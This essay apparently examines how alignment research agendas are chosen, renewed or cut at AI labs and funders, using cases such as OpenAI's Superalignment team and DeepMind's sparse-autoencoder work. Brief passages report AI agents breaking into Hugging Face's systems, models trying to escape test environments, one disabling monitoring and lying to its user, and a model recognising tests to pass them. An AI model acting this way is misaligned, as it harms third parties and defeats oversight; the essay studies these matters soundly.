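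Neither side's denials help much in deciding which account is right. As Understanding AI notes, a company that had punished dissent would have strong reasons not to admit it, and people who had leaked secrets would probably deny doing so. Written reasons, dates, and the treatment of other employees who used disappearing messages would be better evidence. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports Balesni's claim that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. He later said part of him hoped the cause was just a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer, an explanation that would require no hostility to their research.

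Some evidence suggests that the dismissals were not simply retaliation. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development, and that Korbak had written that he was glad OpenAI let him do so. Other companies also guard model designs. Anthropic excluded them from what its staff should share with METR, even though it gave METR's people access similar to an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR.

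The best evidence of differing aims comes from an earlier decision. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. According to the company, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR eventually conducted a limited inquiry. Glaese and Korbak both worked on safety and apparently both accepted an investigation, but she also had to protect the company's secrets. The result resembles the bargains that Cyert and March described.

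The dismissals show that a research agenda can suddenly lose its main advocates through a decision that wasn't formally about research, but they don't show that OpenAI rejected it. The company says it still invests heavily in the subject, and that preserving the ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry. The three researchers partly share this position. It also makes commercial sense, because a company that avoids a profitable design loses less if its rivals avoid it too.

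The effect on people who stayed could be larger. Korbak reports that former colleagues are afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders, though OpenAI says it forgives mistakes made in good faith. A polyarchy doesn't protect agendas that nobody proposes. If half the researchers with a good but commercially costly idea keep it to themselves, its chance of approval halves from 76% to 38%, however open-minded the evaluators are. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers. Such protection would help people who report a danger, but a manager could still turn down their next proposal without giving the report as the reason.

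Two people who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI had broader complaints, neither of which identified an alignment agenda that had lost resources. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't specify why he was going. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT because she feared the revenue would eventually weaken the company's promises to users.

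### The case that safety sells

Many people in the industry would say this conflict is exaggerated because customers want models that follow instructions, tell the truth and don't delete their files. A company that neglects alignment will lose those customers, so companies already have a commercial reason to fund the research.

The history of training on human feedback supports them. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method then became part of ChatGPT, and few other lines of research have done as much for a company's revenue.

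Failures of alignment have also become expensive. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts by models to escape their test environments or evade monitoring. Astra reportedly disabled a monitoring system during a task and lied to the user about it. Businesses don't want to buy models that behave this way, and a company that has to pause training loses time to its rivals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has pointed out that companies may also face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to care about people who aren't their customers.

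This argument is strong for faults that customers notice but weaker for rare failures, harm to third parties such as Hugging Face, and a model that behaves well whenever anyone checks. A customer can't easily tell a model that is aligned from one that is good at appearing aligned, and may prefer the second if it is cheaper. Liability helps only if a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

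The overlap between safety and commercial interests can also be temporary, because the commercial case for an agenda can disappear while the safety case stays the same. Chain-of-thought monitoring is an example. In 2024, having models reason in writing served both safety and revenue, but by 2026 a less expensive way to reason had begun to separate the two.

### Funders with interests of their own

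Outside funders have no release dates to meet, but some of their money comes from people who have invested in an AI company. According to Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large investment round, Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences. Three apparently separate sources of money for alignment research therefore have donors who bought shares in the same company, though they may since have sold or given away shares.

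An Anthropic shareholder has a reason to like research that the company can use and to dislike research suggesting that its methods can't work. The public record doesn't show that this has affected grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, although the institute wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. A halt would be very bad for Anthropic's shareholders. Coefficient's grant to Resolution also funds work that may challenge the companies' methods. These donors may have invested partly because they cared about safety, so the same concern could explain both their shares and their grants.

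The OpenAI Foundation has the largest financial conflict, because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A 1% fall in the value of its assets would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it had approved by December 2026. The foundation has a charitable mission, so it may accept such a loss to prevent a disaster. But an applicant who wants to prove that OpenAI's safeguards fail would be asking the company's controlling shareholder to fund the work.

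When British ministers announced the first grants from the government-backed Alignment Project, they also announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined as supporters. The ministers would probably prefer not to embarrass either company. The expert reviewers provide some protection against that preference influencing the grants, since they don't depend on the ministers' relations with the companies.

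Evaluators and advisers may also have ties to applicants. For example, two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yoshua Bengio, an adviser to the Alignment Project, had ties to LawZero. Neither case shows that anyone favoured their own group, and the field is so small that a funder who excluded everyone with such ties would have few experts left. But the risk of favouritism is greater in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's polyarchy than in the Alignment Project's hierarchy. A funder that owns shares in an AI company creates the opposite risk, that it will reject work to protect its own interests, and applicants can get around that only if another funder doesn't own the same shares.

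## How agendas are continued, cut or stopped

The researcher with the detector got two staff positions, but ten months later a manager gave them to another team. An agenda that takes years needs its money, chips and staff approved again at every budget round, often by people who had no part in starting it. Each round may need only one person's approval, but over time the approvals form a hierarchy, in which a single refusal can end the work.

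### Surviving six reviews

Suppose a good agenda has an 85% chance of renewal at each of six independent reviews. It survives all six with probability 0.85⁶, or 38%. If it has two sponsors who judge independently, and either can renew it, it loses its funding at a review only when both refuse. That has probability 0.15², so the agenda survives all six reviews with probability (1 − 0.15²)⁶, or 87%. A weak agenda with a 40% chance of renewal from each sponsor at each review survives all six 0.4% of the time with one sponsor and 7% with two.

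| Arrangement | Good agenda survives | Weak agenda survives |
|---|---|---|
| One sponsor, six reviews | 38% | 0.4% |
| Two independent sponsors, six reviews | 87% | 7% |
| Two sponsors whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, six reviews | 58% | 2% |
| Two independent sponsors, each of whom leaves for good after refusing once | 61% | 0.8% |
| One sponsor, two reviews | 72% | 16% |

The 87% figure applies only if a sponsor who refuses the agenda once considers it again at the next review. If refusal is final, adding a second sponsor helps much less. The benefit falls by about as much if the two sponsors tend to make the same errors. Holding fewer reviews also protects a good agenda, but it protects a weak one even more. Two independent sponsors protect a good agenda more, and a weak one less, than one sponsor who reviews the work a third as often.

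Successive reviews are rarely independent. If one manager conducts all six and never changes her mind, they amount to a single review, and the good agenda survives 85% of the time. A reorganisation can therefore endanger an agenda even if nobody intends it to, because a new manager reviews the work afresh and may reject it.

### Superalignment at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To check that this system was aligned, the researchers would use AI models to help people evaluate other models, and automate the search for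 bad behaviour and suspicious internal computations. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

The announcement worded the pledge of computing power in two ways. Near the top, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds like a promise to the team. Further down, it promised the same amount over four years to solving the problem, and said it expected many teams to contribute. In both versions, the amount was 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had four times as much computing power, the pledge would equal 5% of the new total.

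Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised share, citing half a dozen anonymous sources. OpenAI did not respond to him. The sources said the team's chips came out of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth.

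A four-year programme with a quarterly budget faces sixteen reviews. Even with a 95% chance of adequate resources at each, it would have only a 44% chance of getting them at all sixteen. A firm pledge could have exempted the team's chips from these reviews. But the promise had no agreed measure and nobody could enforce it, so managers could still decide the team's allocation each quarter.

The team also lost its sponsor, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever stayed on the payroll until May but never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win it more chips. Most of them thought the shortage grew worse after November, but one said it had existed from the start. If so, the team was short of chips even when it had a co-founder's support.

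After both leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. It did not claim that the research had failed. The team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and a source told Kahn that the lack of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. Replying to Leike's criticism, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote about rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe.

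Part of the agenda continued at Anthropic under Leike. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another author of the weak-to-strong experiments, also moved there. Those who stayed at OpenAI may have found it harder to keep publishing this work. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He had resigned a month before the team ended, so he couldn't have seen firsthand what happened to its members afterwards.

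### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved away from sparse autoencoders, their main line of work, but kept their team. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few features out of a very long list. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one recognisable concept. But nobody knows which concepts a model uses, so they had no correct list to compare the features with.

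Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried the autoencoders on a practical job, recognising prompts from users who intend harm. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples of the model's raw internal activity. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which were from different collections and used different jailbreaks.

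The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The probe itself also got worse when the researchers replaced the model's original activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding useful information.

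The researchers wrote that this result would not have changed their plans on its own, but that other groups had found similar weaknesses. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor data. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both.

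The team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. It said it might resume the research if it saw a direction that was both important and tractable, or if there was significant progress on the method's core problems. In the meantime it would study models with planted deception, models that reason in writing, and the differences between models.

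The researchers appear to have made this decision themselves. They present the reasons as their own, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the later change of strategy as his team's decision. Google has not said whether anyone more senior had to agree. Senior managers had little reason to object, since the team was asking to do different work without asking for more people.

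The later change went much further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team abandons the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. It argues that researchers should instead measure their progress on a proxy task, an objective test that gives evidence about the real aim. The team thinks it made significant mistakes in 2024, when it worked on autoencoders that could reproduce a model's activity more accurately from fewer features. It succeeded, but it didn't know how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people across the field now work on pragmatic interpretability.

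### Mission Alignment at OpenAI

In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Mission Alignment team. Accounts differ on whether the team did alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, says that the company created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* agrees that the team explained the mission to staff and the public, but adds that the team also had some responsibility for safe AI development, such as making sure that the company's operations were consistent with the mission.

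OpenAI's material supports the narrower description. Its biography of the team's head, Joshua Achiam, published for an online event in October 2025, describes his job as helping with "defining and evangelizing the mission" (OpenAI, 2025). The host credited his team with much of the company's work with philanthropists, academics and outside experts. Achiam spoke of "the safety teams" as separate from his own, and said they had told him they wished they could run more experiments.

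None of this describes a line of technical research with its own theory of what will work. Achiam had done safety research earlier, and a team member may have done some on the side. But on the public evidence, Mission Alignment had no alignment research agenda for OpenAI to cut. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its chief futurist. He left in the summer.

| | Superalignment | Sparse autoencoders | Mission Alignment |
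|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI's leadership | Apparently the researchers themselves | OpenAI, but it is unclear who |
| Stated grounds | No finding against the research; afterwards, a preference for testing current models | Negative results, published in detail | No research result |
| Where people went | Both leaders left; OpenAI reassigned about 25 others | The team stayed together | Seven employees moved to other teams |
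| Where the work went | Partly to Anthropic | Basic research got a lower priority, but the tool stayed in use | Unknown |

Google DeepMind's decision is the only one that outsiders can check. A group that builds a better autoencoder can repeat the test and show that the team was too pessimistic. The experiments that the Superalignment team lacked the resources to run left no results to check.

### Why a score helps

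An agenda that produces measurable results every quarter has an advantage if managers are even somewhat more likely to renew work when they see progress. Suppose they renew an agenda 95% of the time if it has shown a visible gain since the last review, and 70% of the time if it hasn't. Work on a benchmark shows a gain before 80% of reviews, and a theory agenda before 20%. The benchmark work then has a 90% chance of renewal at each review, and the theory agenda has a 75% chance. The chance of surviving six reviews is 53% for the benchmark work and 18% for the theory agenda, even though the example doesn't assume that either is more valuable.

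A benchmark also allows much faster research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a training method and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program would then score the result.

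The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect result it closed. They combined scores from several benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

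The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well by luck.

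The comparison therefore gives little evidence on whether agents have better ideas than people, but a lot on how much it helps to be able to try again. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, and a researcher cost $150. At those rates, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. A manager can see such an agenda improve within days, and can stop it cheaply if it doesn't.

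In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the similar scores don't mean the two versions are almost equally well aligned.

The agents also tended to settle on one approach. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following earlier papers. When the researchers made agents propose more novel methods in two further runs, benchmark scores were as high or higher. In the simulated conversations, the novel method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy. Automated research may therefore add many attempts to an agenda but few different ideas,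 unless somebody asks for them.

### Work without a reliable score

Agents can improve a score only if one exists. Chen and colleagues name two alignment problems that are hard to supervise: scalable oversight and uncovering knowledge that doesn't show in a model's answers. They also point to failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark, or that appear only when a model works for days. They worry that this may make alignment improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

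Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a further danger in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. On some alignment tasks, neither people nor AI systems can reliably tell good work from bad. Even without trying to sabotage anything, automated researchers could then produce a convincing safety case with a serious mistake in it, leaving everyone confident in a model that was not aligned.

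A score can also improve while the problem remains. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. As Google DeepMind recounts, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers then weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. A manager who looked only at the first number could have concluded that the training had solved the problem and that studying the model's internals was unnecessary.

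The autoencoders also had a score, which improved steadily for a year and made the work look successful long before anyone had asked what it was useful for. The DeepMind team responds by choosing better scores and questioning them regularly. It limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, after which a researcher looks for a proxy task and moves on if there isn't one. The detector would pass this test because its inventor can try it on a model with planted deception, but the two mathematicians would probably fail.

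*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this policy keeps whatever work beat the simple methods, even if other work would have led to more understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The DeepMind team replies in effect that ambitious reverse-engineering is one bet among several and should continue. The team wants results that matter within about ten years, so the policy suits its aims. But if every team adopted it, hardly anyone would be left to pursue the other approaches.

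### Why fund the less promising approach

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) distinguishes exploitation, which means improving what an organisation already does, from exploration, which means looking for something new. Exploitation produces benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from results will tend to do more and more of it, even if this harms the organisation in the long run.

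March simulated an organisation with an official set of beliefs. Members learn from these beliefs, which change to match those of the members who know more. If members learn too quickly, they all agree before the organisation has learned what the best-informed among them knew. Slower learners keep other views for longer, and the organisation ends up knowing more. Some turnover can also help, because newcomers haven't yet adopted the official beliefs. In alignment research, then, turnover may be useful among researchers but harmful among the managers who renew their work.

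In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its scientists between rival methods. Suppose method A has a 60% chance of success if all ten researchers work on it and a 58% chance if eight do, while method B has a 15% chance with the other two. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.42 × 0.85), or about 64%. The community does better with two people on B, even though everyone agrees A is more promising.

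Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can produce such a split without a planner. If everyone on a successful method shares the credit equally, each of ten people on A can expect 6% of it. With the eight-to-two split, each person on A can expect 7.25% and each on B 7.5%, so people have a reason to join the smaller group. This incentive works for academics who choose their own topics. A company's employees work where their manager puts them, and a manager who assigns each person to the most promising method will put everyone on A.

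The DeepMind team reasoned partly in this way when it suggested that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. It thought the method still had some use, but that another researcher would now achieve more elsewhere. A team can judge this only if it knows what other groups are doing. If several laboratories read the same negative results and dropped the method at the same time, autoencoder research could go from having too many researchers to too few.

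Kevin Zollman studied that risk in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). One of his examples is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods, try whichever looks better and share their results. If everyone sees every result at once, a run of misleading results can lead them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that share fewer results, or whose members hold stronger initial opinions, take longer to agree but are more often right. Groups with both features, however, may stay divided for far too long.

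Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later ran simulations in which limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few researchers, little data and a small difference between the methods. Much of alignment theory probably meets these conditions, but benchmark work doesn't, because it produces data from hundreds of quick experiments. None of these models determines how large the neglected group should be, and the benefit in Kitcher's example disappears if both methods would fail for the same reason.

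### Agendas nobody can end

Protection also keeps weak agendas going. In the example of the six reviews, a weak agenda passes an average of 0.7 reviews before it fails if it has one sponsor, and 1.7 if it has two. A good agenda passes an average of 3.5 with one sponsor and 5.5 with two. The second sponsor therefore adds about two periods of work to each good agenda and one to each weak agenda.

Whether a second sponsor is worthwhile depends on how many weak agendas were started, because generous renewal costs much less after a careful first decision. The two-of-three committee described earlier approved about eight good agendas and 19 bad ones. If each of these had a second sponsor, the funder would pay for about 16 more periods of good work and 19 more of bad. If the funder had started all 100 agendas without screening, it would pay for about 20 more periods of good work and 89 more of bad.

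Weak agendas also take up places that others need. Suppose an institute has room for ten agendas and all of them are weak. If each has one sponsor, a review opens up six places on average. If each has two, it opens up between three and four. If every agenda has a sponsor who never rejects it, no places open up, and a contractor with a new idea can't get in, however good the idea is.

Sponsors may find it especially hard to stop work they started. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students decided how a fictional company should spend its research money. After bad results, those who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it more new money than those who had inherited someone else's choice. This was a classroom exercise, but a head of research who has spent years defending an agenda has more reason than a student to hope it will recover.

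Theoretical research is most vulnerable to this problem. If the two mathematicians have no theorem after three years, a sponsor who likes them can always conclude that the question is harder than expected, even if their approach is hopeless. The DeepMind team avoided this by comparing its favourite method with a simple alternative, although it had reasons to want the favourite to do better.

### Longer terms

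A funder can also protect an agenda by reviewing it less often and forgiving early failure. The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, supported people for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first renewal review was fairly lenient, and scientists who weren't renewed got two more years of funding while they looked for other support. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health usually ran for three to five years and paid for a specific project, and renewal depended more on early results.

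The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with nearly 400 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on standard grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time. By their preferred estimate, HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also explored newer topics and published more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more successes and more failures if the funding encouraged scientists to take risks.

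But HHMI did not assign its funding at random. It chose scientists it expected to do well, and its experts may have seen promise that past publications don't show. The programme also brought more money, prestige and detailed feedback, so the longer funding term may explain only part of the difference. Both groups were among the best young scientists in their field, so the result may not hold for average ones. Citations are also a poor guide to whether an alignment method would work on a future model.

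The economists' findings therefore support giving long terms to a few proven people more strongly than giving them to every agenda. The two mathematicians, who need little besides salaries, would gain the most from five secure years. A long appointment would help less with an agenda that needs computing power. The Superalignment team, for example, kept its salaries while managers turned down its requests for computing power.

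## How to set up or check a selection process

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a share of its computing power, but managers could still refuse the team's requests every quarter. A research director can look for gaps like this before any proposals arrive, and a board member or outside auditor can do so afterwards. All three can follow the same eight steps, with the director keeping a written record and the other two asking to see it.

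### Before any proposals arrive

The director begins by listing everyone who can grant or refuse the posts, chips, models or permission to publish that an agenda needs. Organisation charts leave people out, so she should trace a few recent projects and ask who could have stopped each one. The list is incomplete if someone who isn't on it stops a project, as the security staff did with the detector.

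She then states whose objective counts. One sentence may be enough, such as "We value harm prevented to anyone, customer or not, and a delay of under a month doesn't count against a proposal." Evaluators can then recognise private reasons. This step has failed if votes split by department, or if people keep giving reasons that the statement rules out.

Third, she estimates how serious each error is by asking every evaluator privately how many failed agendas one success would be worth (V, in the example of the 100 proposals). Nobody knows the exact number, but a range may be enough. In the example, requiring two approvals out of three was best for any V between 3.9 and 21, so evaluators whose guesses range from 5 to 20 don't need to agree on a number. The estimate is incomplete if it counts the money wasted on bad agendas but puts no figure on good ones turned down. The director should also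 be suspicious if the figure changes after somebody's favourite has lost a vote.

The fourth step is to choose the approval rule and write it down, including what happens when an evaluator is absent. In the example, a two-of-three committee passes about 27 proposals in 100. If a real committee passes only five, the proposals may be worse than the director assumed, or the members may be waiting for unanimity despite the rule.

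### Scores before discussion

Evaluators should submit their scores and reasons before they learn what anyone else thinks. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, had panel members score independently in 2020, when the pandemic moved a meeting online. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites a Finnish study in which two panels judged the same proposals, and discussion did not make their verdicts more consistent. The panels' agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, both after discussion and when the reviewers' separate scores were averaged.

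*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which discussion moved about one application in ten across the funding line, more often down than up. Some of those changes may have corrected factual mistakes. The director can check whether that happens in their own process by recording the scores before and after discussion, with a reason for every change.

She can also count unanimous votes. Three independent evaluators who are each right 70% of the time agree unanimously on 37% of proposals. They would agree unanimously on 90% only if each were right about 97% of the time. If a committee is nearly always unanimous, its members probably discussed the proposals before voting or make many of the same errors.

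### A reserve for a dissenting sponsor

The sixth step is to set money aside for someone who disagrees with the committee. Suppose each of the 100 proposals costs one unit and the budget is 40 units. On average, the committee funds 7.84 good proposals and 19.44 bad ones, for a total of 27.28, which leaves 12.72 units. It turns down 2.16 good proposals and 70.56 bad ones.

A fourth evaluator, as accurate as the others and independent of them, now reads the rejected proposals. She approves 70% of the good ones (1.51) and 30% of the bad ones (21.17), or 22.68 in all. The money covers 56% of these, so she picks by lottery. The reserve funds about 0.85 good projects and 11.87 bad ones, and is worthwhile only if V is above 14. The lottery doesn't affect this threshold because it removes the same share of good and bad proposals.

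At V = 20, the reserve adds about 5 to the committee's net value of 137. At V = 5, it loses 7.6, so the director should keep the money. The table shows how much the reserve's value depends on whom she chooses as sponsor and what the sponsor reads.

| How the 12.72 units are spent | Good projects gained | Bad projects gained | Pays if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all rejected proposals, no sponsor | 0.38 | 12.34 | 33 |
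| Independent sponsor reads all rejected proposals | 0.85 | 11.87 | 14 |
| Independent sponsor reads only those with one committee vote | 1.27 | 11.45 | 9 |
| Sponsor copies a random committee member half the time | 0.75 | 11.97 | 16 |
| Sponsor always copies a random committee member | 0.58 | 12.14 | 21 |

The reserve is less valuable when the sponsor's judgements correlate with the committee's. A sponsor who always copies one committee member is as accurate on average as an independent sponsor, but she adds no new judgement. The reserve is harder to justify if she shares the committee's mistakes only about good agendas. If she copies a member on half of the good agendas and judges the bad ones independently, V has to be above about 20. A sponsor from another field who recognised 90% of the good agendas the committee had missed would lower the threshold to about 11.

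Restricting the sponsor to the proposals with one vote improves the result and saves her from reading 31 others. But the improvement depends on the committee's errors being independent. If its members all dislike the same kind of theory, good proposals of that kind will get no votes, and she will never see them.

In this example, the reserve is whatever money the committee left over. A director who wants to protect it must set it aside before the committee meets. The reserve has failed if the money ends up funding the committee's own choices, or if the sponsor spends it on her own group.

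### Are lone supporters right?

Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has let each reviewer in one programme guarantee funding for a single proposal, which funders call a golden ticket. Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine learning conference, by measuring how often other researchers cited them within two years. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have beaten choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points. The papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers chosen at random.

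In a yes-or-no vote, a runner-up and a lone supporter's favourite may each get one vote out of three, but scores distinguish them. Wang's result suggests that the sponsor should start with the proposals with the highest average scores.

The test has gaps, however. Wang found no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. He also had to infer enthusiasm from scores, but a reviewer with only one ticket might base her choice on something her scores don't show. More seriously, average citations can't show whether lone supporters are better at finding rare, enormous successes, which is the purpose of the ticket.

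The venture capital model of Malenko and colleagues is about rare successes. In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of backing at least one company that returns ten times its cost is 55.7% when one partner's support is enough, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity. These figures come from assumptions about how unequal returns are, so they don't contradict Wang's data. A director who believes one agenda might be worth more than all the others combined has a reason to let the sponsor ignore the averages, but other directors should follow them.

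### Stopping rules and rejected proposals

Before a project starts, the director and the researcher should agree on what would end it, when, and who decides. The researcher's criterion could be that by month nine her detector must flag eight of ten previously unseen models with planted deception. The agreement should also bind the company: if it doesn't give her the checkpoints by month two, the nine-month deadline is paused until it does. With that clause, the manager who closed her project would have had to deal with the missing checkpoints first.

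The two mathematicians can't promise a theorem, but they can name two outsiders who will judge after two years whether the partial results justify continuing the work. Stopping rules have failed if people rewrite them after seeing the results, or if no project ever triggers one.

The eighth step is to keep every rejected proposal, with its scores, the reasons for rejection and the evidence that would change the decision, and to reread a sample after a year or two. Funders rarely see how work they would normally reject turns out, but Wang describes one case. An American stimulus law let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had scored below its usual funding cutoff, and their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cutoff.

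The reserve gives a company similar evidence, but slowly. At 0.85 good projects a round, ten rounds would produce eight or nine, and the company may not be certain which ones they were. It can use the file of refusals sooner, to find out who refuses what. The company isn't really using the file if nobody can produce last year's refusals, or if rereading them has never changed a decision.

### Lotteries near the funding line

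Reviewers often agree about the best and worst proposals but not about those in between. In the Swiss data, Heyard and colleagues measured reviewers' agreement (where 1 is perfect) at 0.82 to 0.85 across all the proposals in one large scheme. In a fellowship scheme where panels discussed only the middle group, agreement was 0.31 to 0.50.

Their method estimates each proposal's rank, corrects for strict and lenient reviewers, and attaches a range of uncertainty. Proposals whose range lies clearly above the funding line get money, those clearly below it don't, and the rest go into a lottery. Three of the five fellowship panels would have needed no lottery under this method. In the medicine panel and the science and engineering panel, it would have drawn two winners from four candidates. The lotteries were small partly because the foundation chose a narrow range to limit controversy.

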